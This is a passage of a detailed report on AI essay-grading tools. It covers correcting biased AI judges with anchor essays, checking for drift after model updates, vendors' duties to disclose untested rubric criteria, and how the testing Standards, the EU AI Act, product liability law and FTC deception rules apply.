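The smallest numbers in the table are optimistic because the researchers tested again after every five essays and stopped at the first clear result, which makes a chance finding more likely. Measuring a bias also takes more essays than detecting it. With five essays, the teacher's estimate would have a margin of error of at least 0.7 points, which is too wide for choosing a correction.

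### Correcting a harsh or generous tool

Sunkavalli tested how much correcting all of a judge's scores by the same amount helps, using the Brazilian essays' total scores, which range from 0 to 1,000. The twelve AI judges had similar correlations with the human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56, but their average severity differed by up to 219 points. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's average error from a set of anchor essays, subtracted it from the judge's scores on 400 other essays, and measured the typical remaining error.

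| Anchor essays | Typical error on other essays |
|---|---|
| None | 191 points |
| 10 | 167 points |
| 30 | 162 points |
| 100 | 160 points |

The first ten anchor essays provided most of the benefit. Sunkavalli recommends 30 to 100, because a correction based on very few essays can be quite inaccurate for a particular judge. With 100 anchors, a method that also stretched or compressed the scale reduced the error to 154 points, which was not clearly better. A more complicated method that matched the whole distribution of scores did worse, with an error of 178 points.

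Rerunning the tool won't remove much of the remaining error, which comes from disagreements about particular essays. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that a majority vote over five runs raised a small Qwen model's accuracy at choosing the better of two answers from 46.3% to only 48.2%.

The correction mattered most for pass-or-fail decisions. Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 and examined Amazon's Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheaper judges.

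| | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed | Wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 56% of all essays | 1% | 57% |
| Corrected with 100 anchor essays | 10% | 16% | 26% |

The corrected judge wrongly failed far fewer students but wrongly passed many more, and it still got about a quarter of the decisions wrong. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the twelve judges should make such decisions unassisted, even after correction. The human scores, which came from websites that mark practice essays, also contain errors, so the true error rates may differ. On one set of American essays with trained raters, however, the uncorrected judges wrongly failed 11% to 86% of all essays, while a trained human wrongly failed 4%.

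A single correction works only if the tool is equally harsh on everyone. On the Brazilian essays, the judges averaged 62 points too high on the weakest fifth and 216 too low on the strongest. Part of this pattern is a statistical artefact, because the essays with the highest human scores include some that the human marker overrated. Sunkavalli therefore sorted the American essays by one rater's scores and compared the judges' scores with the other rater's. The pattern held on two of the four sets, disappeared on one and reversed on the last.

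The history teacher could do the same if a colleague has scored her anchor essays. She would sort them into weak, middling and strong by the colleague's scores, then compare the tool's scores with her own within each group. With ten essays in each group, the margin of error is about half a point, so only a large difference would be clear.

Rounding corrected scores also causes a problem on short scales. If the tool is 0.6 points too generous, a 4 is corrected to 3.4 and then rounded to 3. That takes off a full point and leaves the score 0.4 points too low. Keeping the decimal avoids this.

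She also needs a separate correction for each criterion. When Sunkavalli had the judges give the same Brazilian essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, some judges' severity shifted by up to 0.79 standard deviations. The audit tested corrections only on total scores, so it doesn't show how well they work for a single custom criterion.

### Checking again when the model changes

A label or a correction can become wrong as soon as the vendor switches model versions. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays. The last column shows whether 20 anchor essays would usually be enough to notice the change.

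| Change of model | Change in average score (out of 1,000) | Usually detected with 20 essays? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | No |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | Yes |

If a school used Sonnet 4.5 in the autumn and Sonnet 4.6 in the spring, its students' writing would seem to have become much worse even if it hadn't changed. Correcting each version with its own scores on 100 anchor essays would remove the false decline on average, and the remaining error would be within 13 points in 95% of cases.

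A teacher can detect a change in the tool without marking any more essays. She keeps the tool's old scores for her anchor essays, has it score the same essays again from time to time, and tests whether the average has changed. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays gave at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger changes, with false alarms about 5% of the time. The 19-point change needed about 100 essays. These figures use the average of three runs per essay, so a teacher who ran each essay only once would be somewhat less likely to detect a change.

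An alarm shows that the scores have changed, but not whether they are more or less accurate. Yang and colleagues compared successive releases of the MiniMax models on several sets of human judgements and found no significant difference in accuracy in any of nine comparisons. The teacher would have to compare the new scores with her own marks again before choosing a new correction.

A vendor could automate most of this. The software could store each teacher's anchor set, rerun it after every model update, and change the label back to "not tested" until someone reviewed the results. Computing costs are unlikely to be the main obstacle, since Sunkavalli's whole audit used 110,571 requests to AI models and cost about $460. The teachers' time spent marking the anchor essays is the larger expense.

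## Who is responsible for telling users about the limits

A vendor could build most of these labels and automatic checks, but its duty to the history teacher depends partly on what it knows about her criterion and partly on what it has led her to expect. Her school, the company behind the language model and the teacher herself also bear some responsibility.

### Three reasons for silence

When a rubric row shows a score without a warning, the teacher can't tell whether the vendor knows the tool judges that criterion badly, never tested the tool on it, or had no chance to because the teacher invented the criterion.

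| The vendor's position | Example | What it owes the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| It has poor test results | "Historical accuracy", if internal tests show that the tool rarely notices false dates | A warning beside the criterion, or no score |
| It could have tested but hasn't | "Organisation", which thousands of teachers use | A "not tested" label now and a test soon |
| It couldn't have tested | "Uses both sources from Tuesday's lesson" | A "not tested" label, a request for the sources and a way to check the tool |

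A vendor with poor test results has little excuse for hiding them, because a warning takes one sentence and a teacher would otherwise have to mark dozens of essays to discover the problem. It is harder to decide when a vendor without test results knows about a problem. If a company's support staff have answered forty complaints about essays that scored high despite containing invented facts, the company knows something is wrong even if nobody has run a formal test.

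If vendors had to disclose only the weaknesses they knew about, a vendor could avoid warning anyone by never testing its tool. So vendors should also disclose when they haven't tested a criterion.

When a teacher makes up a new criterion, nobody is to blame for not having tested it, but the vendor knows it is untested and the teacher may not. Some tools offer to draft criteria with the vendor's own AI. The vendor can't excuse the lack of testing for those criteria, because it chose the wording and could have limited the drafts to criteria it had tested.

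### What a teacher can infer from a score

Vendors rarely state that their tool can judge a particular custom criterion. A teacher infers that it can because it accepted her wording and returned a score. The philosopher Paul Grice used the term "implicature" for what a speaker conveys without saying it. In his best-known example, a professor writes a reference for a student who wants a job in philosophy, but mentions only the student's good English and regular attendance. Readers assume the professor is trying to be helpful and would have praised the student's philosophy if he could, so they conclude that the student is no good at it.

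The history teacher can reason in a similar way. The vendor knows she will use the score for feedback or a grade. If the tool couldn't judge historical accuracy, a helpful vendor would have told her, so she concludes that it can.

When a grading tool returns a 3 out of 5 under the heading a teacher chose, with a comment, in the same format as every other row, she has reason to conclude that it can apply her criterion. If the vendor also advertises that the tool can apply any criterion, her conclusion is quite reasonable. An input box alone would be weak support for it, because people type all kinds of things into search engines without expecting every search to succeed.

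Grice also held that speakers can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves. The professor could have added that the student was a superb philosopher. A vendor can do the same by displaying "Historical accuracy: 3 (not tested)". A general notice that AI can make mistakes doesn't cancel the implicature, because it would also be true of a tool that judged historical accuracy very well.

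### Misleading without lying

If the vendor knows that the score for historical accuracy is close to meaningless, whether the vendor is lying depends on exactly what the row displays. The vendor is responsible for that content because its staff chose it, much as a food company is responsible for the words on its packets.

The philosopher Jennifer Saul defines lying narrowly, according to a review of her book *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said*. Slips of the tongue and figures of speech aside, people lie if they say something they believe to be false while taking themselves to be guaranteeing its truth. A misleading statement can be true. Saul's example is Bill Clinton's remark about Monica Lewinsky, "There is no improper relationship," which was true if the relationship had already ended, but suggested that there had never been one.

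"Historical accuracy: 3" is harder to classify because it isn't a complete sentence. Saul discusses a similar problem in an example about two nurses. One holds up a bottle of heart medicine and asks whether a patient called Dave has had enough. The other, who wants Dave to die, replies, "Dave's had enough." This could mean enough heart medicine, or enough of whatever is in that bottle. On Saul's account, an incomplete remark is a lie only if the speaker believes every acceptable way of completing it is false.

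A rubric row that shows 3 out of 5 for historical accuracy could mean that the essay deserves that score, or only that the model returned a 3 for that field. The second reading is true whatever the essay contains. If it is acceptable, the vendor is misleading the teacher without lying to her. But most teachers would find it very odd, so the vendor can't safely claim even that it didn't lie.

The fault of a vendor that has never tested the criterion depends on what the row implies. If it implies that the tool judges the criterion well, the vendor may sincerely believe that, and its fault is carelessness. If it implies that somebody has checked that the tool does so, the vendor knows this is false. Researchers could ask teachers which of the two they take the row to mean.

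Philosophers disagree about whether misleading is better than lying. Saul argues in *Just go ahead and lie* (2012) that it isn't, if everything else is equal. Webber (2023) summarises her reasons: liars and misleaders can have the same intentions, cause the same harm and use much the same means. Clea Rees thinks misleading is generally worse, because it exploits people's trust in what a speaker implies as well as what the speaker says. Webber thinks lying is generally worse. But they are arguing about which kind of deception is worse, so even on Webber's view, a vendor can't excuse itself just by pointing out that it said nothing false.

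The vendor might add that the teacher drew the conclusion herself. Jonathan Adler finds a similar argument in Kant. On this argument, rational adults are responsible for their own inferences, so someone who misleads is only partly responsible for the false belief, while a liar is fully responsible. Saul replies by comparing two mugging victims, one who stays in safe areas and one who wanders through dangerous areas with a bulging wallet in view. The second victim helped bring about the mugging, but the mugger is no less guilty.

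The book's reviewer isn't convinced, because a misled person has to form a belief, while a mugging victim doesn't have to do anything. This objection is fair if the teacher could easily have checked her belief, but much weaker if checking means marking thirty essays by hand and the vendor's advertising encouraged the belief.

### Who can test, and who pays for mistakes

A vendor can save teachers a lot of work by testing each criterion once for all of them. If a good test needs 200 essays, each marked by two people who spend five minutes on the criterion, it takes about 33 hours. A teacher who checks the tool on 30 essays at the same speed needs 2.5 hours. Once 14 teachers use the criterion, the vendor's test takes less time than their separate checks. If 2,000 teachers use it, their checks would take 5,000 hours in total.

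The vendor's test would show teachers which criteria aren't worth checking, but it wouldn't replace local checks, because accuracy varies between groups of students. But only one teacher uses the criterion "uses both sources from Tuesday's lesson", so it makes more sense for her to check it than for the vendor to.

Students have even less control over the tool than teachers do, since the school buys it and the teacher switches it on. If the tool grades grammar too harshly, a student may spend weeks practising grammar that was already good enough. Ohio State's *AI and Auto-Grading in Higher Education* (2025) notes that institutions such as MIT Open Learning stress disclosing the use of AI in grading, because students have a right to understand how their work is evaluated. But a student who knows only that an AI was involved can't tell whether a low score is worth challenging.

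A correct score can also mislead if nobody explains it. The book chapter *How Are Subscores Reported* describes Daisy, a ten-year-old whose parents took her to a psychologist to find out whether she had a learning disability. She did very well in reading and vocabulary, but one of the tests reported subscores that compared her abilities with each other rather than with other children's. On such a scale, a low subscore may only mean that a child is even better at something else, which parents can't know unless the report includes an explanation.

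### The vendor's defence

A vendor could reply that its tool is valuable because it follows whatever instructions a teacher gives it. Teachers are trained professionals who choose the criteria and make the final decision. Nobody requires them to publish how accurately they grade, and their accuracy could be low, judging by the Durham markers, who barely agreed on how to rank the same essays.

Exhaustive testing is also impossible. Even fifty common criteria in ten subjects and five age groups make 2,500 combinations. At 33 hours each, testing them would take more than 80,000 hours of marking, or about fifty people working full-time for a year. The vendor would also have to rerun the tool on all the marked essays after every model update.

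That the tool is general-purpose is a better defence for the company that makes the language model, which can't foresee most of its uses, than for the grading vendor, which has picked one use, written instructions for it and sold it to schools. The vendor doesn't know which criteria teachers will type, but it knows that the tool will turn each of them into a score. The vendor is right that letting teachers use any criterion is valuable, but a duty to label untested criteria wouldn't stop anyone from using them.

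**Teachers are professionals.** The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main American guidelines for testing, give this argument some support. Under the Standards, users must collect evidence for any use beyond the one a test was designed for, according to *Educational Measurement* (2026), a reference work from the National Council on Measurement in Education.

But a history teacher's training covers history and teaching, not how a particular model handles a particular criterion. Her final approval is also a weak safeguard. The Greek teachers gave scores well away from the fair ones after seeing a wrong suggestion, and the experts who rated teaching videos missed more than half the planted errors. She remains responsible for what she controls, such as defining the criterion clearly, uploading the right sources and deciding how much the score counts. A score that helps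 a student revise a draft needs less evidence than one that decides which set the student joins.

**Nobody publishes human graders' accuracy.** Ohio State similarly complains that researchers treat human scores as the benchmark without questioning their reliability, although fatigue and subjective interpretation affect them. It adds that people can systematically audit and improve AI systems.

Large exam programmes do publish checks on their scoring. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that, on a random sample of answers, automated scoring met all the agency's performance criteria for every question in its reading and writing tests. The system passes answers to human scorers when its confidence is low. The agency also discloses that the system did badly on those answers, and regards this as evidence that the confidence threshold is picking out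 the difficult ones.

Individual teachers publish nothing like this, but a harsh tool can lower marks in every school that uses it, while a harsh teacher affects only her own classes, and her students can ask her to explain a mark. The vendor has a point about fairness. Its figures should appear next to figures for two human markers, and nobody should blame the tool for failing to match teachers who disagree with each other.

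A vendor can't test everything, but it can display "not tested" without marking a single essay. It can start by testing the combinations that most customers use and leave the label on everything else. It also doesn't have to guarantee good results on a criterion that a teacher invented. If she sees the label and uses the scores for grades without checking them, she has knowingly taken that risk.

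An honest vendor that labels most of its criteria "not tested" may lose sales to a competitor that has done even less testing but shows no labels. The industry could avoid this problem if every vendor had to follow the same labeling rules.

### Many hands

At least four parties influence a score for historical accuracy, and each knows something the others need.

| Party | What it controls | What it should tell the others |
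|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The language model and its updates | Known weaknesses, and when a version changes |
| Vendor | The instructions to the model, the answer format and the screen | Test results for each criterion, and which model it uses |
| School | Which tool to buy and what the marks count towards | How much checking it expects, and how students can appeal |
| Teacher | The criterion, the source material and the final mark | What the criterion means, and what she has checked |

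In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described "the problem of many hands", the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for a computer system's failures when many people contributed to it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) lists it with three other barriers to accountability that Nissenbaum identified: bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it.

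Chehbouni and colleagues address the 45 questions on the LLJ Cards to "LLJ users", the people who design and run an AI judge. In a school, neither the teacher nor the vendor could complete the cards alone. The teacher can explain what she wants to evaluate and what good work looks like, but only the vendor can say which prompts it tried and whether it tested the judge.

The Code of Fair Testing Practices gives separate guidance to test developers and test users. It notes that the roles can overlap, for example when a state education agency commissions a test and then makes decisions based on the scores. A teacher who writes her own criterion also does part of a developer's job, usually without a developer's data or training.

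### The moral crumple zone

When it is unclear who is responsible for an automated system's mistake, people may blame whoever was closest to it, even someone who had little control. Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which was misleading because that tank stayed full. Managers had also ignored repeated problems with the plant's filters.

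Elish's other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they failed to recover from a stall they should have been able to correct. Under certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. American aviation rules also give the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft's operation. Elish argues that automation has spread control over a flight among many people and machines, but responsibility has stayed with the pilot.

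A grading tool that requires a teacher's approval can produce the same result on a much smaller scale. If a student receives an incorrect score of 3, the software has worked as designed because it returned a permitted number, and the teacher is on record as having approved it.

In the 1980s, a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, while its display indicated that it had not delivered the dose. People blamed the manufacturer rather than the technicians. Elish points out that the technicians couldn't have known about the fault except from patients who felt pain. The accidents also became public only after months of inquiries, when investigators had already established who was at fault.

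The history teacher fits Elish's description only partly. She has the essay in front of her, she has more time than a pilot in an emergency, and she can mark the row herself. But she loses much of this control if her school bought the tool to halve marking time and still expects her to catch every mistake. She is then in a similar position to the reactor operators, who, according to Elish, had too little information and authority to put things right.

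Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly after well-publicised accidents, but most grading errors are small and private, which could make them even harder to trace to the vendor. A parent who thinks a mark is unfair will probably complain to the teacher, and nobody may compare that mark with thousands of similar ones from other schools.

### What the testing Standards require

NCME, the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and the American Psychological Association publish the Standards. The current edition, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*, is from 2014, and a revision is under way. AERA announced the revision committee in June 2024 (*Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024), and in 2026 AERA and NCME held a session on major changes proposed for several chapters, including the one on educational testing. Respondents to a survey by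 Zahner, Steedle and colleagues recommended that the new edition address AI and automation (*Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*).

The 2014 edition already contains clauses that fit a rubric well. The first three in the table come from its *Validity* chapter, and the others come from AERA's *Standards for Reliability/Precision* (2014).

| Clause | What it requires | What it could mean for an AI grading tool |
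|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Tell users if nobody has evaluated a common or likely interpretation of a score, or if the evidence contradicts it, and caution them strongly | A "not tested" label or a specific warning |
| 1.14 | Give evidence for interpreting subscores, the differences between them, or a whole profile | Evidence that "organisation" and "use of evidence" measure separate qualities |
| 1.15 | Give evidence for interpreting small parts of a test, and warn users if they are likely to do so against the developer's advice | A warning on each row if the vendor stands behind only the total |
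| 2.3 | Report reliability for every total score, subscore or combination that people will interpret | A figure for each criterion |
| 2.4 | Report the precision of differences between scores if the interpretation emphasises them | The margin of error when a tool identifies a student's strengths and weaknesses |
| 2.7 | When scoring involves judgement, report how consistent raters are with each other and how consistent a student's results are over repeated measurements | Separate figures for the marking and for the student's performance |

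The comment on clause 2.3 rules out publishing reliability figures only for total scores when people also interpret the subscores, so a tool that displays five rows of scores needs more than figures for the whole essay. The comment on clause 2.7 includes a warning about halo effects.

Clause 2.4 matters because comparing two scores combines their errors. NCME's *Subscores I* (2025) shows a sample score report for Mary, who got 12 out of 30 in mathematics and 17 in science. She might decide that mathematics is her weak subject. The report at least gives her the range of the middle half of scores in each subject, so she can see whether 12 is unusually low.

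If two scores are equally reliable and equally spread out, and their errors are independent, the reliability of the difference between them is

(r − c) / (1 − c)

where r is the reliability of each score and c is the correlation between them. Suppose the tool's scores for organisation and use of evidence each have a reliability of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.70. The reliability of the difference is (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or about 0.33. Only a third of the variation in the differences would reflect real contrasts between the two qualities, so a teacher should be very cautious about telling a student that evidence is a strength and organisation a weakness.

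Other clauses are relevant to the figures that vendors advertise. Under the comment on clause 1.9, anyone who reports agreement between raters should state whether it means exact agreement or agreement within a certain number of points. The comment on 2.19 calls it unacceptable to say that a test has a reliability of 0.90 without describing the method and the sample. The *Validity* chapter also stresses the need to check that judges apply the intended criteria and aren't influenced by irrelevant features such as handwriting. A vendor whose tool grades historical accuracy would need to show that fluent prose doesn't raise the score.

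### Whose duty a custom criterion is

The Standards make developers and users jointly responsible for validation. Developers must supply evidence for the uses they intend, and users must judge whether that evidence applies to their own situation. Clause 1.4 requires users to justify any interpretation that nobody has validated, which seems to make the teacher responsible for every custom criterion.

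The *Validity* chapter, however, gives users this duty when their interpretation differs from "those supported by the test developer". A vendor that promises to mark against any criterion appears to support all of them. The vendor could answer that the chapter makes developers responsible only for "specified uses", and that "any criterion" doesn't specify anything. The wording fits a conventional test, whose developer decides what it measures before anyone buys it. It fits much less well when users decide what the product measures after they buy it.

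A sensible division of responsibility would require the vendor to provide evidence on the criteria it puts in templates, drafts with its own AI or features in its advertising. The vendor would label all other criteria as untested, and the teacher would have to justify relying on them.

It is also debatable whether the Standards apply to classroom marking at all. AERA (2018), the official Spanish edition, explains in its introduction that instructors' own tests generally can't meet them rigorously. It distinguishes everyday aids to judgement from products that claim to use the concepts and techniques of professional testing. The history teacher's own marking belongs with the everyday aids, but a company that advertises QWK figures or agreement with trained raters is claiming to use those concepts. Calling its product an assessment instead of a test wouldn't exempt it, because the Standards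 apply according to what a product does.

According to the same introduction, developers should follow every applicable standard unless they have a sound professional reason why it is irrelevant or technically unfeasible. A vendor could reasonably use this exception to skip a full test of a criterion like "uses both sources from Tuesday's lesson", but hardly to leave out a two-word label.

The teacher may still struggle to evaluate any evidence she gets, because vendors often keep their prompts and scoring methods private. NCME notes that the 2014 revision of the Standards identified this tension between proprietary algorithms and users' need to evaluate them, in tools such as automated essay scoring. The three organisations can't enforce the Standards themselves, but courts and regulators have repeatedly recognised them as generally accepted professional practice.

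## What the law requires vendors to disclose

As of December 2026, the law does little more than professional standards do to make vendors publish accuracy figures. The EU has passed rules that would require such figures, but they don't apply until December 2027. The United States relies mainly on a general ban on deceptive business practices, and England's exam regulator oversees exam boards rather than software companies.

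To see how the rules differ, suppose the history teacher adds "originality of thought" to her rubric. The tool accepts it and gives a student 2 out of 5, with a fluent comment. The vendor promises on its product page that the tool can mark against any criterion, but has no evidence about this one and doesn't know whether the tool judges it well.

### Why the EU classes grading tools as high-risk

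The European Union's *AI Act*, adopted in 2024, sets extensive requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists systems "intended to be used to evaluate learning outcomes", even when a school uses the results only to steer students' learning. A tool that scores practice essays could therefore be high-risk even if the scores never count towards a final grade.

The Act gives its reasons in Recital 56, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles. According to the copy published by DATUREX, a German data protection firm, these systems may determine the course of a person's education and career, and so affect their ability to earn a living. Badly designed ones may also discriminate, for example against women or people with disabilities.

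Article 6(3) contains an exemption, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* notes comes with a duty to document why it applies. A system on the list escapes the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed
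- it detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- it does only preparatory work for an assessment

A proposed score is much closer to the assessment itself than the Act's examples of preparatory work, which include indexing and translating documents. Seeing the proposed score can also move the teacher's own score closer to it. Both points weaken the argument a vendor might make that its tool is preparatory because the teacher approves every score.

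A tool that checks marks after the teacher has given them has a better case. Recital 53 gives almost exactly this example, a system that checks whether a teacher has departed from her usual grading pattern. The "second grader" that Olivos and colleagues propose works similarly.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people. Profiling roughly means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of someone's life, such as their behaviour or performance at work. Tracking a named student's "originality" over a year would probably count as profiling, though scoring one anonymous essay may not.

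### What the instructions must contain

Under the Act, the vendor is normally the "provider" and the school is the "deployer". The European Commission's *Article 13* page sets out what a provider must tell a deployer. The provider's instructions must be complete, correct and clear, and must include the information in the left column.

| Required information | What it could mean for "originality of thought" |
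|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Whether the vendor offers the tool for scoring this quality |
| The level of accuracy the provider has tested and users can expect, with its metrics | Agreement with trusted markers on originality |
| Known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy | A warning if unusual essays tend to get low scores |
| Performance for particular groups, when appropriate | Separate results for students writing in a second language |
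| Help with interpreting the output, where applicable | What a 2 means, and what it doesn't |
| Measures for human oversight | How a teacher can check or override the score |

Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their life, which matters when a vendor replaces the language model. The vendor must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions.

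Article 14 requires the vendor to design the tool so that the person overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and override it. The article also mentions automation bias. An override button alone would hardly be enough, because a teacher also needs some way to tell which scores she might have to override.

The instructions go to the school, but Article 13 does not require the vendor to put the accuracy figure beside the score. A vendor could give the head of IT a careful 40-page document that the history teacher might never see. The duty to make oversight effective gives some support for a short label on the row itself.

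Article 25, as amended by the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also requires the company that supplies the language model to agree in writing with the vendor on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply.

Under the same article, a school that turns a general chatbot into a grading tool can become its provider, with a provider's duties, if the change in intended purpose makes the chatbot high-risk. The original company must then tell the school about the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, unless the company had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

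### How a sales page can widen the duty

A tool's intended purpose depends on what its vendor says in marketing as well as in the instructions. Under the definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers*, "intended purpose" means the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, its technical documentation and its "promotional or sales materials and statements".

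Suppose a vendor's instructions list ten tested criteria, but its product page promises to mark against any criterion a teacher can write. The product page is part of the evidence of what the tool is for, so a regulator has good reason to conclude that scoring an unlisted criterion such as originality is an intended use, and that the instructions should cover it.

The vendor could avoid this by advertising only the ten criteria and describing the rest as experimental. It would have to do so in both its instructions and its sales material, because both count towards the definition. A disclaimer deep in the instructions wouldn't cancel a contradictory promise on the home page.

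### Would one overall accuracy figure be enough?

The Act doesn't mention rubric criteria, so what vendors must disclose about them depends on how a regulator reads more general wording. A vendor would point out that Article 13 refers to "the level of accuracy", in the singular. If its tool agrees with trusted markers on 78% of scores, the vendor could publish that number and explain how it measured agreement.

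The rest of the article makes this reading hard to defend. The vendor must also disclose known and foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy, and the choice of criterion is one of them. As in the earlier example, an average of 78% can hide one very weak criterion. A vendor that knew about the weakness and published only the average would omit the circumstance that matters most. Its instructions would also not help the school interpret the five separate scores in the output.

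The case is weaker when the vendor hasn't measured how accuracy differs between criteria, because it can't disclose figures it doesn't have. But the Act covers foreseeable circumstances as well as known ones, and enough studies have found large differences that a vendor can hardly call them unforeseeable. A reasonable minimum would be separate figures for the criteria the vendor has tested and a clear statement that grading on the others may be much less accurate.

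More detailed rules may eventually settle this. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), a paper from a think tank on European regulation, explains that the Act covers so many technologies and uses that general criteria for accuracy are hard to write. A standard that suits both medical scanners and essay graders is unlikely to mention "use of evidence". Under the Digital Omnibus, the Commission must request technical standards without undue delay, and education could get more specific ones.

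### The delay until December 2027

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III.

The duties apply to a tool put on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Tools intended for use by public authorities (which would probably include many state schools) must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

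It isn't clear whether a new language model counts as a significant change in design. The vendor might call it routine maintenance because the screen looks the same. But some model updates in Sunkavalli's audit made scores much harsher or more generous, and a regulator could reasonably consider that significant. Typing a new criterion into an existing box probably doesn't change the design.

Vendors and schools already have a weaker duty to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", considering how the systems are used and whom they affect. A school could meet this duty partly by teaching staff that a score for a custom criterion may be untested. The Omnibus clarifies, however, that nobody has to guarantee a particular level of knowledge.

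Breaches of most duties will be punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so one with a turnover of €10 million would face a fine of at most €300,000. People affected by a system can complain to a national authority and, for some important decisions, obtain an explanation from the deployer.

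In December 2026, the vendor has no duty under Articles 13 to 15 for the criterion "originality of thought". If it launched the same tool in January 2028, its main options would be to test the criterion, stop offering it, or disclose that it had no evidence.

Disclosure would help a vendor comply with Article 13, but it might not satisfy Article 15, because a vendor without evidence can't show that the tool's accuracy is appropriate. A vendor that labels a criterion "not tested" could therefore meet its moral duty to the teacher without meeting its legal one. The vendor might reply that it tested the tool on a representative range of criteria and that the teacher supplied this one herself, and regulators will have to decide whether to accept that argument.

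### Why a wrong grade isn't product damage

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) lets a person harmed by a defective product claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It applies, through national laws that implement it, to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

The Directive counts software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and its recitals mention AI systems. It therefore covers online grading tools. A tool on sale before the deadline generally stays under the 1985 rules, though a substantial modification can bring it under the new ones.

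A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable uses and how the manufacturer presents it, including the labelling and instructions for use. So a vendor's promise that its tool can grade anything could raise the standard a court applies. But according to the recitals, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

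But the Directive compensates only certain kinds of damage:

- death or physical injury
- medically recognised harm to psychological health
- damage to property, other than the product itself or property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes

A wrong grade isn't on the list of harms that can be compensated. Neither is a lost scholarship, because the recitals exclude purely economic loss. They also state that discrimination alone doesn't trigger liability. A student might have a claim if the tool destroyed the only copy of her personal writing, but not if it gave that writing an unfair 2 for originality.

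A student who became clinically depressed after a wrong grade would come closest to having a claim. The Directive covers psychological harm, but she would still have to prove that the tool was defective and that the defect caused her illness. The Directive eases the burden of proof in some complex cases, though it is hard to see the score for one essay as a failure of safety. Her other options would be claims under national contract, negligence or discrimination law. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make some fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

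The Directive gives the vendor almost no reason to disclose that it has no evidence for "originality of thought". Its rules on presentation fit the problem quite well, but its list of damage leaves out the harm a grading tool is most likely to cause.

### Deception and omission in American law

The main US federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority Is Limited* explains that both false claims and omissions can be deceptive. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) still uses a test from 1983, according to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*. Under this test, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something likely to affect the consumer's choices. When a company aims a product at a particular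 group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. For a grading tool, that would usually be a teacher or a school administrator.

In its 1984 *International Harvester* decision, about tractors that could spray hot fuel at farmers, the FTC said that a company deceives customers if it tells a half-truth or if its silence implies something false, such as that the product is fit for its normal use. Merely failing to mention a fact about which the company has given no impression isn't deceptive. The FTC found the tractor company's silence unfair but not deceptive.

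A normal-looking score for originality seems closer to the first situation, because it implies that the tool can judge originality. The vendor could answer that it only offered to apply the teacher's words, and that "originality" is a matter of opinion.

### The Workado order

The closest case concerns Workado, a company that sold software for detecting AI-written text and claimed it was more than 98% accurate across all types of AI-generated text. In *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the FTC alleged that the model could accurately classify only academic writing, although Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy. On AI-generated text that wasn't academic, it was right about 53% of the time, and an FTC official said that the product ["did no better than a coin toss"](FTC).

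According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, Workado agreed to an order that the FTC made final on 28 August 2025. The company admitted no wrongdoing, and no court ruled against it. Under the order, it may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and send the FTC compliance reports. The proposed order also required it to post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim, but the FTC's announcement of the final order doesn't list this among the main terms.

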